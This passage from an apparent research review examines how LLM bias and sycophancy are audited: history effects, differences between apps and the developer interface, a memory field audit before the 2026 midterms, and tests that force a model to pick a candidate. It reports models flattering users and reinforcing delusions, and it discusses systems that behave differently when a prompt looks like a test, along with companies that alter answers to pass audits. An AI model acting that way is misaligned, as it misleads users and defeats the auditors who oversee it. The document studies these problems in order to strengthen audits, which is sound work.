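Conversation history can increase sycophancy even when it isn't about the user. When the researchers used unrelated conversations of the same length as the user's own history, sycophancy rose by 15 points in Llama 4 Scout, 9 in Gemini 2.5 Pro and 5 in GPT 4.1 Mini. For Gemini and GPT 4.1 Mini, this was close to the effect of the user's own history, so much of that effect may have nothing to do with the user. The Llama figures are less reliable because some long histories made the model produce nonsense, and the researchers had to exclude 55% of its unrelated histories and 38% of its real ones.

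The study found no significant differences in these effects by gender or political views, but 38 people are too few to rule them out. It did find a difference between users with a history and users without one. When users ask Gemini whether they behaved badly, it is more likely to say yes to a newcomer than to someone whose profile it has. This is a conditional bias even if it affects every group equally.

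However, this isn't evidence that the effect grows with each message, because Jain and colleagues compared answers with and without a history and did not test the same person's history at several lengths. They expect more than two weeks of use to lead to stronger mirroring, but the study can't confirm this. GPT 5.1, the newest of the five models, showed no significant change, which suggests that a long history doesn't have to make a model more agreeable.

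### When the model guesses the user's politics correctly

In response to the second set of questions, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT 4.1 Mini suggested US government policies on subjects such as abortion, immigration and taxes. The students saw one answer written with their history and one without it, and rated from 1 to 4 how well each matched their views.

On average, the history made no significant difference. But answers matched people's views more closely when the model had also inferred those views accurately. When people rated the model's guess about their politics "very accurate", the match was about 0.4 points higher for Claude and 0.24 points higher for GPT 4.1 Mini than when the model had declined to guess. This makes sense, because a model can hardly tailor an answer to views it hasn't identified.

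The evidence for this is weaker than for the advice results. The same people rated both the guesses and the answers, and the analysis doesn't adjust for people who tend to rate everything highly. Such people could produce part of the association even if history had no effect. The students gave the two answers different ratings in 48% of pairs, but the study didn't compare two answers that were both written without history, so some of those differences may be random variation.

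### Simulated partisans

The students in Jain and colleagues' study mostly used AI as they normally would. In *AI Pandering*, Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2026) instead had a DeepSeek model play five kinds of American, from a right-wing populist to an anti-establishment progressive, and argue with ChatGPT and Grok. These simulated users discussed immigration, elections and vaccines in a confrontational, curious or sympathetic tone. They did not state their ideology, but the researchers gave them beliefs about each subject and instructed them to persuade the chatbot.

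*AI Pandering* reports that the chatbots moved towards the user's initial viewpoint in 60% to 90% of conversations. They also recommended different news sources to different users and expressed different levels of confidence in the same facts. The difference in confidence is the most worrying finding because it goes beyond matching the user's tone. The effect appeared quickly and was strongest for users with extreme views.

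A chatbot equally likely to move towards the user or away would move towards the user 50% of the time, so the low end of the range, 60%, could be a modest effect, while the high end, 90%, would be a large one. Movement towards the user isn't always a fault, since a chatbot that agrees with someone who correctly argues that vaccines are safe may be responding to the evidence. Differences in a chatbot's confidence in the same claim are better evidence of bias.

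The replay problem also affects this study. Bisbee and colleagues repeated each combination of user and tone 100 times. The opening messages for a given combination and subject were very similar, but later ones depended on what the chatbot had said. The conservative and progressive users also made different arguments from the start. The results therefore show what happens when such people argue with a chatbot, but they don't isolate the effect of the chatbot's guess about their ideology.

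The rule for ending a conversation makes growth especially hard to measure. The simulated user stopped when it judged that it had convinced the chatbot or never would. Conversations in which the chatbot agreed quickly therefore end early, and later turns come disproportionately from those in which it took longer to agree or never agreed. An auditor who compared the second answers with the eighth could see agreement fall even if every chatbot became more likely to agree as a conversation went on.

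### An early shift or steady growth?

*AMEL* (2026) tests length more directly by measuring how earlier messages shift a model's judgements after histories of 5, 10, 20 and 50 turns. The shift was almost exactly the same at every length, with a correlation of −0.001 between length and bias. The test has no histories shorter than five turns, so the full effect could appear after one message or only after five. When the earlier messages were balanced, judgements did drift as the history grew, but only very slightly.

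This is good evidence against steady growth beyond five turns in that kind of task. It may not apply to conversations in which the user reveals more personal information over time. Fifty messages that all push in one direction may give a model little more information than five would, but the fiftieth message in a real chat might be the first to mention the user's religion.

A conversation can also expose a disparity that the first answer doesn't show. *Evaluating Bias in Spoken Dialogue LLMs for Real-World Decisions and Recommendations* (2025) describes a test of models that take speech as input. The researchers chose cases in which the models had given every speaker the same negative answer, then challenged that answer over four more turns. How readily a model changed its answer varied with the speaker, mainly by apparent age for Qwen2.5 and by apparent gender for GLM-4-Voice. But because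 the researchers chose cases with no initial difference, any later difference would look like growing bias, even if it arose by chance.

Among these studies, only those that used FairMT-Bench's scripts report a clear rise in the rate of bias per answer, and the questions in those scripts became more leading as the conversation went on. DyMT-ESB mainly shows that more answers give bias more chances to appear. Jain and colleagues show that having a history can affect a model's answers, but not that a longer history has a greater effect.

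An auditor could settle much of this with recorded histories by cutting the same person's history after 1, 5, 20 and 80 queries, adding the same final question each time, and repeating each version often enough to measure random variation. Running the same test with unrelated conversations of equal length would separate the effect of what the model has read about the user from the effect of length. The auditor could also change only one line in the history, such as the user's stated religion, to measure whether the model treats two users with otherwise identical histories differently. Because the conversation is fixed, this test would miss cases where the model's earlier answers affect what the user asks later, such as when a tenant never learns enough to ask about an appeal.

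## Do tests through the developer interface describe what users get?

Most of the results so far come from the developer interface, where an auditor can send thousands of prompts cheaply and control what the model reads. Most people use a chat product instead. Researchers who compared the two found that their answers differed, sometimes widely, and not always in the same direction. A result from the developer interface is therefore good evidence about a model, but weaker evidence about the size of a disparity in the chat product.

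### What a chat product adds

A chat product places several other components between the user and the model. Each can create a disparity or hide one:

| Component | How it could create a disparity | How it could hide one |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Tells the model to distrust certain news media | Tells the model not to give voting advice |
| Memory | Reveals the user's religion, health or politics | Records that the user wants to hear both sides |
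| Web search | Returns pages that mostly favour one side | Supplies facts that correct a stereotype |
| Router that picks a model for each request | Sends some topics or users to a weaker model | Sends sensitive questions to a model that reasons first |
| Filters on inputs and outputs | Block one group's topics more often | Remove openly offensive answers but not subtle ones |

In July 2025, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) reported that xAI had added an instruction to Grok's system prompt to assume that some information in the media is biased. Users accused the chatbot of leaning further right. In one answer, it called electing more Democrats "detrimental" and cited the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. The report doesn't prove that the new instruction caused this answer, and testing the model without that prompt could not have settled the question.

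Memory is harder to reproduce because it differs for every user. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) analysed data that 80 ChatGPT users had requested under European privacy law and donated. Only 4% of the 2,050 memory entries followed an explicit request to remember something. About 28% contained personal data as the law defines it, and 54% of participants had an entry in one of the law's most sensitive categories, such as health. These last two figures are approximate because GPT-4o labelled the entries and agreed with human annotators only 74% of the time. Still, many users' memories contain possible triggers for bias that they never asked ChatGPT to store.

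### The same questions in 800 accounts

Wang, Ho and Koyejo (2025), in *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations*, paid 400 ChatGPT users and 400 Gemini users to paste 13 set questions into their own accounts and copy back the answers. They also sent the questions repeatedly to the same models, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, through the developer interface. One question asked for five companies to recommend. Tesla appeared in 93% of the answers from the developer interface and 35% of those from users' own accounts. Patagonia appeared in 91% and 37%, respectively.

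On all nine questions that asked for recommendations, answers varied more in users' accounts than through the developer interface. Personal information may explain some of this difference, but the study can't show how much. Each participant asked each question only once, so differences between users can't be separated from random variation. The products' system prompts, search tools or temperature settings could also have made answers more varied for everyone.

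The Tesla comparison shows that the developer interface poorly represented what users saw. The greater variety doesn't show that groups were treated unequally, because the comparison pools all the participants, who were Black women, Black men, White women and White men in equal numbers.

### Gaps that remain with memory off

In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) compared seven systems from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini with the closest versions on the developer interface. They used new accounts with memory off to exclude the effects of individual users. They also disabled search where they could, sent each question to both interfaces within seconds of each other, and repeated everything five times.

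Scores on nine benchmarks averaged 3.4 percentage points higher through the developer interface than in the apps. The largest gap was in a test of sycophancy. The researchers described a personal dispute in two versions, with the moral roles reversed, and counted how often a system sided with the writer both times. Claude Haiku 4.5 did this 28.4 percentage points more often in the app than through the developer interface, and Gemini 3 Flash in its fast mode 19 points more often. An auditor who tested only through the developer interface would have underestimated sycophancy in both apps.

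The evidence on social bias is weaker. On a benchmark that checks whether models rely on stereotypes, GPT 5.4 Thinking scored higher than GPT 5.3 Instant through the developer interface (92.8% to 91.5%) but lower in ChatGPT (90.8% to 93.9%). The test had only 200 questions, so the 1.3-point lead through the developer interface amounts to fewer than three questions.

The correlation between the systems' rankings in the app and through the developer interface averaged 0.52 across all nine benchmarks. It was 0.11 on a benchmark where every system scored between about 92% and 96%, but 0.96 on one where scores ranged from 12% to 63%. Large differences between models are therefore more likely to carry over to the apps than small ones.

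Auditors can't close the gap simply by copying the app's settings. When Wang, Baumann and colleagues added publicly circulated versions of the companies' system prompts, the average absolute gap fell only from 6.5 to 6.4 points. Changing the temperature or the amount of reasoning also had little effect. The circulated prompts may be incomplete or out of date. A company may also run a different version of the model in its app, in which case part of the gap would come from the model rather than the components around it.

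Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, compared longer conversations in ChatGPT with ones run through the developer interface. They had a model play users with conspiracy theories, signs of mania or pseudo-scientific ideas. Research assistants pasted its messages into ChatGPT by hand, and the team ran the same 14 scenarios through the developer interface. The research assistants graded 20 replies per conversation for harmful behaviours, such as flattery and reinforcing delusions, and for helpful ones, such as suggesting outside help.

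GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour through the developer interface as in ChatGPT, where it suggested outside help 40 times as often. GPT-5 behaved somewhat worse in ChatGPT than through the developer interface, though the gap was smaller. No fixed correction can therefore convert a result from one interface into an estimate for the other.

The exact ratios are uncertain, because there were only 14 conversations per condition and the graders' overall scores had a correlation of 0.52. The behaviours also aren't disparities between groups. But OpenAI offered these two versions specifically so that outsiders could evaluate the models in ChatGPT, which makes a large gap more troubling. One possible cause is OpenAI's router, which moves particularly sensitive ChatGPT conversations to reasoning models. Kirgis and colleagues point out that outsiders can't test this at scale.

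### A field audit before the 2026 midterms

A field audit can measure the effect of memory in real accounts by switching it on and off for the same person. A Princeton group did this in the last four days before the November 2026 US midterms (Algorithms+Elections Project, *What does ChatGPT say about the election?*, 2026). The group recruited 160 ChatGPT users in Texas, Ohio, Michigan, Iowa and Maine, which all had competitive Senate races.

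Participants first answered a survey about their party, ideology and voting plans, and the researchers did not share the answers with ChatGPT. Participants then installed a browser extension that sent questions through their own accounts. Some questions were about the candidates' positions, the effects of tariffs or local election news. Others were requests for voting advice, for example for someone who cared most about the cost of living. The extension sent each question twice with memory on and twice with it off.

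Two model judges, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1, rated each answer from −3 (favours the Democratic side) to 3 (favours the Republican side). They received all four answers to a question together in random order, with no indication of which ones had used memory.

Repeating each question gave the researchers a noise floor for every user. Let P₁ and P₂ be the scores with memory on, and T₁ and T₂ the scores with it off. The effect of memory is

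average of the four gaps |Pᵢ − Tⱼ| − average of |P₁ − P₂| and |T₁ − T₂|

Suppose a user's answers score 1 and 1 with memory on, and 0 and −1 with it off. The four gaps between settings are 1, 2, 1 and 2, which average 1.5. The gaps within settings are 0 and 1, which average 0.5. The effect is the difference between these averages, 1. If memory made no difference, all four answers would come from the same distribution, and the two averages would be equal over many repetitions.

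The gap between settings was 0.12 standard deviations larger than the gap within a setting (p < 0.001), or roughly 0.1 points on the seven-point scale. The project's summary describes the baseline as the gap between two answers without memory. With that baseline, the figure would also rise if memory made answers more variable without changing their average.

This measure ignores direction, so the project also calculated how far memory moved answers towards the user's own party. The average shift was 0.10 standard deviations (p < 0.05), or about 0.08 points, which is equivalent to one answer in twelve moving by a full point and the rest not changing. If the shift is equal for both parties, memory moves Democrats' and Republicans' answers about 0.17 points further apart.

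Some users may have seen much larger changes. The unsigned measure, like the flip rate discussed earlier, is not very sensitive to modest shifts. If scores follow a bell curve, moving a user's average by half a standard deviation of the random variation raises the measure by only about 0.07 of a standard deviation. The project's example is a Michigan Democrat who cared most about protecting democracy. An answer without memory scored 0, while one with memory scored −3 and recommended the Democratic candidate. But single answers vary by chance, and the project chose this pair as an illustration.

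In another example, the answer given to an Ohio Republican scored −1.5 without memory and 0 with it. This counts as a shift towards the user's party, even though the second answer was more balanced. The average shift therefore shows that answers depend on the user, but not that they became more one-sided.

The judges found open endorsements in only 2 of 576 voting-advice answers. Both came with memory on, but this would happen by chance a quarter of the time if memory had no effect. The project found no substantial differences in tone or sources, and attributes the slant to what the answers emphasised.

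The design is strong because it compares each person with themselves. For instance, if a judge leans slightly left on every answer, the lean cancels out of the signed comparison. But the blinding was probably imperfect, since an answer that mentions the user's job reveals that memory was on. Participants could also hide parts of answers before sharing them. If they hid the most personal parts, the audit may have underestimated the effect.

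The participants were volunteers who installed an extension and used one product in five states over four days, so the size of the effect may differ for other users. The shift towards the user's party was significant only at the 5% level. Because the project also measured answer length, sources, tone and which candidate came first, a correction for multiple tests could make that result inconclusive. The project describes its analysis as preliminary and says the numbers may change.

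For now, the audit is good evidence that memory changes ChatGPT's political answers slightly, and weaker evidence that it moves them towards the user's side. Laboratory tests with memory profiles or stated party labels found much larger shifts, though they measured other outcomes. The audit also doesn't capture all personalisation, because with memory off a model can often still access a user's full name, approximate location and usage data.

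### Forcing a model to pick a candidate

Ten days before the Princeton audit began, a research group called Convovo tested the developer interface in a very different way. It asked OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and xAI's Grok 4.7 whom to vote for in 479 US races, with web search on. The prompt told the models to name one candidate and not to be evasive. Convovo sent each question three times, which gave 1,437 answers per model. 林 (2026), in *AI也有政黨傾向？*, a Taiwanese news report, gives these counts from Convovo's published data:

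| | GPT-6.1 Sol | Grok 4.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Picked a Democrat | 1,082 | 86 |
| Picked a Republican | 29 | 952 |
| Refused | 313 | 375 |
| Other | 13 | 24 |

Among answers that picked a major-party candidate, GPT chose the Democrat 97% of the time and Grok chose the Republican 92% of the time. As shares of all answers, these figures fall to 75% and 66%. The difference between the models is far too large to be due to chance, but forcing a choice exaggerates weak preferences, as in the test where GPT-4 assigned workshops to Ben and Julia.

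OpenAI replied that the test does not reflect ChatGPT. Convovo's own records support this, because the ChatGPT and Grok apps both refused to answer the same question. Meta made a similar objection to an earlier test of election answers. A Meta spokesman called the findings "meaningless" because they didn't match what people normally experience with a chatbot (Fortune, 2024).

The objection is fair when someone uses such a result to describe the app, but the result still matters because other companies build products on the developer interface, and their users may get similar answers. A refusal also hides a preference without removing it, so the preference could still affect which facts a model emphasises when someone asks a less direct question. Convovo's test does not show that this happens in ChatGPT, and the Princeton audit measured the effect of memory, not ChatGPT's usual lean.

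Even through the developer interface, the results depended on more than the model. When Convovo turned off search and listed the candidates' names and parties, Grok refused all three times in 441 of the 479 races, while GPT did so in 43. Convovo changed both the search setting and the prompt, so this comparison can't show which change mattered. Begeek's *Une étude pointe les biais électoraux du chatbot d'Elon Musk* (2026) reports that the researchers noticed extra instructions in some Grok requests that users couldn't see.

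Search probably matters a great deal for questions about a current race, because a model's training ends well before polling day and it has to get current information from web pages (Miyazaki and Thompson, *Inside AI's election news diet*, 2026). According to IBTimes UK's *Grok Picks Republicans in 92% of US Election Races* (2026), Grok often cited conservative sources in Convovo's test, while GPT relied on Wikipedia and on news outlets that have content deals with OpenAI. But when Miyazaki and Thompson traced what models read about the 2026 Senate races, Grok favoured the New York Times. The sources a model uses may therefore depend on how the auditor asks.

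### When the model changes without notice

An audit can also go out of date without anyone announcing a change. Kirgis and colleagues compared their October 2025 results for GPT-5, tested through the developer interface, with an earlier run from August. In August, GPT-5 showed about ten times as much harmful behaviour as helpful behaviour. In October, it showed more helpful behaviour by a similar margin. GPT-4o's results barely changed, so a difference in the test procedure is an unlikely explanation. The name of the GPT-5 version ended in "latest", so the model was not guaranteed to stay the same.

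Companies sometimes don't notice when their own models' answers change. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) cites infrastructure bugs at Anthropic in 2025 that made Claude's answers worse. The bugs affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at their peak and went undetected for weeks.

Statistical tests can detect such changes from outside. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, collect one set of answers, A, from a reference model or an earlier date, and another set, B, from the system they want to check. If S is the average similarity between two answers to the same prompt, the distance between the sets is

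S(A, A) + S(B, B) − 2 × S(A, B)

If nothing has changed, answers from different sets are as similar as answers from the same set, and the distance averages zero. The Princeton audit uses the same idea but with gaps instead of similarities. A randomisation test like the one described earlier shows whether a distance is larger than chance would produce.

The researchers measured how similar two answers were by counting the positions where both had the same token. With 25 prompts and ten answers to each, the test typically detected a change 77% of the time. In summer 2024, it flagged the Llama models offered by 11 of 31 commercial services as different from the versions Meta had released. One possible reason is compression, which can change a model's stereotypes even when its average score barely changes.

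The test also detected when a model had been retrained on computer code, even though the test's prompts had nothing to do with code. An auditor can therefore notice an update without guessing which topic it affected. But the test doesn't show whether bias went up or down, so the auditor still has to repeat the bias audit.

Newer tests are cheap enough to run all the time. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* describes a method that sends the letter "x" and records the probabilities the model assigns to possible first tokens of its reply. Checking a model every hour for a year would cost about $0.14, compared with $146 for the 2024 test. The researchers monitored 189 services this way for over four months. Among the 14 run by Fireworks, they found nine likely changes, or about two per service per year. However, only 23% of the services they could reach on OpenRouter, a large gateway to AI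 models, return these probabilities.

Chauvin and colleagues avoid this restriction by looking for prompts where two next tokens are almost tied. At low temperatures, a tiny change in the model can make it pick one of them almost every time. If the scores of two tied tokens move apart by 0.05, the chance of picking the higher one rises from 50% to 51% at a temperature of 1, but to 99% at a temperature of 0.01. The auditor finds such prompts by sending random inputs three times each at the lowest temperature and keeping those that produce more than one answer. The method costs about a thirtieth as much as earlier ones that rely only on the model's output, and the researchers tried it on 131 services.

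When a model's weights are public, an auditor can run a reference copy and compare it with the model behind the API. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) takes one API answer to each ordinary user prompt and ranks it among the copy's answers. If the models are the same, every rank should be equally common. *API-TAIL* (2026) also needs only one answer per prompt, but allows for differences in temperature and server set-up so that these aren't mistaken for a different model.

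All of these methods monitor the developer interface, so they can miss changes that affect only the app. For example, they would probably have missed the faulty system prompts behind Grok's 2025 incidents, because those prompts applied only on X. In a chat product, users normally can't set the temperature or see token probabilities, and memory can change from day to day. An auditor can instead turn memory off, send the same few control questions throughout the audit, and check whether the answers drift.

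### Simulated users or real accounts

Simulated users cost far less than real ones. Wang, Ho and Koyejo paid participants $12 an hour and asked only 13 questions because more people dropped out of longer surveys. They also wanted to run a 514-question benchmark, but could afford it only with simulated users. Automating the app with research accounts is cheaper than recruiting people, but it is slow and may break the company's terms of service. Wang, Baumann and colleagues limited themselves to 150 queries every three hours. At that pace, it would take more than a year to collect the 470,000 answers needed to tell a rate of 0.01% from one of 0.02%, so field audits are suited to common effects but not rare ones.

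Simulated users also avoid a privacy risk. Answers given to a real account can reveal a person's health, job or family, even when the question is about an election. In the Princeton audit, participants reviewed every answer before sharing it, and software removed sensitive details. Auditors who use real accounts also need to keep their test questions out of the AI system's stored memories of participants, where they could affect later answers.

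Without field data, nobody knows how closely simulated users resemble real ones. Wang, Ho and Koyejo tested three kinds. Two used real chat histories from strangers, chosen either at random or for relevance to the question, and the model's recommendations varied less than they did in participants' accounts. A test with random histories could therefore understate the differences that users encounter. The third kind used a written profile of an invented user, and recommendations tended to vary more than in real accounts, so a test with profiles could overstate those differences.

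As a compromise, an auditor could ask users to donate the memories the app has saved about them, then run these through the developer interface thousands of times, changing one line at a time, such as the user's religion. This would still leave out the app's system prompt, search and router, so the auditor would then need to check the largest differences in the responses with a smaller field audit.

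## Can a black-box audit be trusted, and what would more access add?

Nearly every result so far depends on the system treating an auditor's queries like anyone else's. If a company can recognise those queries and the auditor has no other source of information, an audit that finds no bias doesn't establish that users get unbiased answers. Auditors can guard against this in several ways, and deeper access to the model also helps, though more with some questions than with others.

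### Why more queries do not help

Suppose an auditor finds that the housing assistant mentions the right to appeal equally often in standard English and in dialect. The assistant may be fair to everyone, or it may be fair only when answering the auditor. If both kinds of system would give the auditor the same answers, those answers can't show which kind is being tested. Sending more queries, even a hundred million, tells the auditor more about the interface being tested but nothing about how the system behaves through any other. *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2026) proves a version of this for companies that give auditors a dedicated interface.

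The argument depends on four assumptions:

- The company can tell the auditor's queries from ordinary ones.
- It is able and willing to answer them differently.
- Some set of plausible answers would pass the audit.
- The auditor has nothing to compare the answers with.

An auditor who can make any of these false may learn something. Testing from ordinary accounts, for example, makes the queries harder to recognise.

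The proof shows what an audit can't rule out, and it is not evidence that chatbot companies deceive auditors. There is a precedent in advertising, however. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 Reuters report that Meta cleaned up the results of searches that Japanese regulators used to find scam advertisements. An audit can also mislead without any deception. A company may run a different version of the model in its app from the one audited, or the model may behave differently when a prompt looks like a test.

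### Giving the auditor something to compare with

An auditor who already knows what good answers look like can partly check whether a company has altered its system's answers to look fair. In *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues, 2025), the auditor holds a private set of cases with known correct answers and uses them to measure both fairness and accuracy. Unaltered answers should contain about as many mistakes as those of other good models on the same task. If the answers look fair but contain far more mistakes, the company may have altered them.

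The reference cases have to stay private, because the check gives no protection if the company knows them. The researchers simulated such audits with small classifiers that predicted employment from US census data or labelled photographs of celebrities. In the easiest of four settings, detecting smiles, the disparity a company could hide shrank towards zero as the number of queries grew. In the other three, a company could still hide some disparity even with 5,000 queries.

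The method should work best for chatbot questions with checkable answers, such as questions about eviction, where a lawyer could list the rights that any answer should mention. Nobody could write such a list for whether someone should change careers. The method also relies on altered answers being less accurate. In the housing example, the fair answer is also the correct one, so it would pass an accuracy check.

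A second source avoids that problem. Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues compare answers from an audit interface with those from the public interface. Two sources rarely match perfectly, so their test allows for some mismatches even when the company is honest. In a simulation with census data, the auditor had to infer gender from first names and was right 94.2% of the time. An honest company would therefore produce about seven mismatches in 127 comparisons, and the test would raise an alarm only if there were more than about a dozen.

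When the audit used 127 of its 750 queries for these comparisons, it had a 70% chance of detecting a company that had altered just enough answers to pass. With about 340, it always detected the company, but the margin of error on the fairness measure was 57 percentage points, against a passing mark of 80%. An auditor with a fixed number of queries may have to choose between measuring fairness well and checking the company's honesty well.

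The paper also gives a formula for the budget that guarantees detection, but it doesn't work as printed. One step divides by the passing mark of 0.8 minus a quantity that is always at least 1, which gives a negative share of altered answers. The argument about single sources and the simulated results don't depend on this formula, though the simulated results again come from a simple classifier.

The comparison also requires that the company not tailor the second source to the auditor, and that someone outside the company estimate how many mismatches would occur without any deception. A company that made this estimate itself could explain away any mismatch by setting the number too high. For chatbots, the most suitable second source is a field audit in people's own accounts. Innocent mismatches would be common, because apps and the developer interface often give different results even with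 memory off. A mismatch would therefore show that one channel is a poor guide to the other, but not that anyone meant to deceive. That may be enough, because an auditor who finds a bias in ordinary accounts doesn't need to prove that another channel was misleading.

### Making the audit harder to single out

Godinot and colleagues hide the auditor's choice of queries with cryptography:

1. The auditor and the company agree on a long list of possible queries.
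2. The company answers all of them and commits to its answers, so that it can't change them later without the auditor noticing.
3. The auditor retrieves the answers to a random selection. A technique called private information retrieval prevents the company from learning which ones.
4. The selection includes a few checks whose true answers the auditor already knows, for instance from the public version of the service. A mismatch on any of these reveals tampering.

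If the company has altered a share f of its answers, and each of k checks works with probability q, the chance of catching it is

1 − (1 − qf)^k

Suppose the company has altered 5% of its answers, and a check detects an altered answer 80% of the time. Ten checks would have a 34% chance of detecting at least one altered answer, and fifty would have an 87% chance.

The researchers calculated detection rates for boosted-tree classifiers on three datasets. Hiding the queries often roughly doubled the detection rate. With fifty checks, the rate rose from 68% to 90% for race in a dataset about criminal reoffending. In the dataset with the most unequal group sizes, it rose only from 1.5% to 2.8%.

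The doubling depends heavily on the study's assumptions. The study set the passing threshold at half of each model's true disparity. It assumed that a company would hide half the disparity in an ordinary audit, but all of it when the company doesn't know which answers the auditor will see. The improvement could be much smaller with a different threshold or a company more willing to risk failing.

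The retrieval step takes under four seconds per lookup, even in an eight-gigabyte database. The harder requirement is a regulator with the power to make the company answer the whole list. To use the method on a chatbot, the regulator would also need to allow for random variation, since a chatbot may answer the same question differently even when the company isn't cheating. A fixed list suits single messages much better than conversations.

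Even an honest audit describes a system only at the time of the test. Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026), in *Fairness Auditing*, show that a simple classifier can become less fair after an audit while still giving the same answers to the audited queries. A larger audit limits how unfair it can become but doesn't eliminate the risk. The 2025 paper on prior knowledge calls for continuous auditing. An auditor could run one of the cheap tests for model changes every day and repeat the full bias audit whenever it detects a change. This requires continued funding and access, and it doesn't solve the original problem if every round uses the same recognisable channel.

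### The dispute over access

In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue that auditors should see inside the model, because it accepts far too many possible inputs for anyone to test and a black-box auditor has to guess which ones matter. A model might also pass a simple test for discrimination while its underlying reasoning remains biased. White-box access lets auditors search for failures more efficiently and study which parts of a model cause them. Casper and colleagues also want auditors to have "outside-the-box" access to training data, documentation and the company's internal test results.

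One of their examples is a model that might answer conservative and liberal users differently. A black-box auditor can only collect answers and compare them. With white-box access, the auditor can also try to train a classifier to predict from the model's internal activity whether the user is conservative or liberal. If no classifier can do this, that is stronger evidence that the model will treat the two groups alike. But a capable model has to represent what users say to respond to it, so auditors will rarely get this result. If a classifier succeeds, the auditor still has to find out whether the model's answers depend on that information.

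Cen and Alur (2024) conclude in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that auditors should have at least black-box access. Models that share training data, training methods or architecture can still behave differently, so none of these alone determines a model's behaviour. Queries provide evidence about the finished system. They also expose fewer trade secrets, and the same test works on models with different designs.

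Cen and Alur agree that queries are not always enough, since they can't reveal a developer's intentions or whether it followed good practice. They propose treating the audit as a hypothesis test to decide when an auditor needs more than queries. A regulator would choose the starting presumption, for example that the system is fair, and set the acceptable risks of wrongly accusing a company and of missing a real bias. Statisticians could then work out what evidence the test requires. A regulator that presumes fairness puts the burden of proof on the auditor, who may then need more access to meet it.

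Both papers treat black-box access as necessary but sometimes insufficient, so they disagree less than their titles suggest. They differ mainly over how often auditors need more access. Casper and colleagues want deeper access whenever the stakes call for close scrutiny, while Cen and Alur think full access is often unnecessary and that audits tailored to each system would not scale.

Cen and Alur also argue that black-box audits work better on AI systems than on human recruiters, because people can misreport how they would decide, whereas an AI system's answers reflect its real behaviour. That is true only if the company connects the auditor to the system its customers use. Similarly, with white-box access, somebody has to confirm that the weights are the ones in use, and the weights do not include the system prompt, the memory or the router.

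Companies object that deeper access could leak valuable models. Casper and colleagues suggest letting auditors run analyses remotely without copying the weights, or work in secure rooms at the company. Confidentiality rules like those for financial auditors could discourage leaks. Remote analysis is the least mature of these ideas, because an auditor could combine some of the permitted results to reconstruct parts of the model.

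### Changing gender inside the model

A January 2026 study by Cyberey and colleagues tests what white-box access adds to a bias audit. The researchers gave each model a set of texts about people, many describing stereotypically male or female traits, and measured how strongly the model associated each text with women or men. Each layer of a model represents the text it processes as a long list of numbers. The researchers used their measurements to find a direction in these numbers that represents gender, called a steering vector.

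They then gave the model loan applications that did not state the applicant's gender. If h is the model's internal activity and v is the steering vector, the altered activity is

h′ = h − (the part of h that lies along v) + λv

The subtraction removes any gender the model has already inferred. Setting λ to −1 makes the representation masculine, and 1 makes it feminine. The researchers tried eleven values in that range, fitted a straight line to the model's decisions, and used the line's slope as the bias score.

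The table compares this score with two ordinary tests, one that stated the applicant's gender and one that gave only a strongly masculine or feminine name. Positive numbers mean that the model was more likely to call men a bad credit risk, in percentage points:

| Model | Gender stated | Strongly gendered names | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.7 | 4.3 | 5.1 |
| Ministral 8B | 1.2 | 2.9 | 2.4 |
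| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.3 | 0.9 | 1.2 |
| Fin-Llama3 8B | −1.1 | 1.8 | 3.7 |

An auditor who tested Llama only by stating the applicant's gender would have found almost no bias, but steering suggested one, and a test using names then confirmed it. Fin-Llama3, a model adapted for finance, seemed to disfavour women when the prompt stated their gender, but steering and the name test both found the opposite. Steering is therefore useful for finding biases that the most obvious prompt misses.

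The steering score is less reliable as a measure of what real applicants would experience. It is the effect of moving λ by 1, and the full range is 2, so Llama's score implies a difference of about 10 points between the two ends. Ordinary prompts might never produce a change that large. The names that gave Llama a gap of 4.3 points were also extreme. When the researchers included names that are at least 90% male or 90% female, the gap fell to 1.3 points. Many applicants might therefore see a difference much closer to the one the simple test found.

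The judicial task, which changed race instead of gender, is even harder to interpret. The models read a defendant's words and decided whether to convict. For Saul-7B, a model trained on legal texts, steering towards the representation of a Black speaker raised the conviction rate by 20 points. Quoting the defendant in African American English instead of standard English raised it by only 2.9 points. When the researchers derived the steering vector from different texts, steering raised the rate by 4.6 points instead of 20.

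When the prompt stated the defendant's race, all four models convicted Black defendants less often than White ones, by 6 to 15 points. Steering had suggested the reverse. Hofmann and colleagues found a similar difference between naming a race and hinting at it through dialect. Steering may have picked up associations more like those that dialect activates. The experiment with names was about credit, so it can't confirm that the large judicial effect would appear with any realistic prompt.

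All the models in the study have about 7 or 8 billion parameters, far fewer than the largest current models. In two other tasks, university admissions and medical diagnosis, the differences were mostly below one point with both prompts and steering, so steering doesn't find a large bias in every task. An auditor can use a high steering score as a reason to look for ordinary prompts that produce the same disparity. Until the auditor finds such prompts, the score shows only that the model could treat people differently.

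### How much access is worth

In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) measured how far auditors could substitute one of these resources for another. They trained small neural networks as auditors and varied each auditor's size, how many queries it could send and how much of the audited model it could see.

Access to internals helped least with measuring a disparity. The researchers created 1,650 small classifiers and had the auditor estimate the gap between two groups' average scores. With a reasonably large auditor, increasing the queries from 4 to 100 cut the average error by 0.04 to 0.10, where 1 is the largest possible gap. Seeing the classifier's internal activity cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense because the gap is a property of the outputs, which the auditor could already see.

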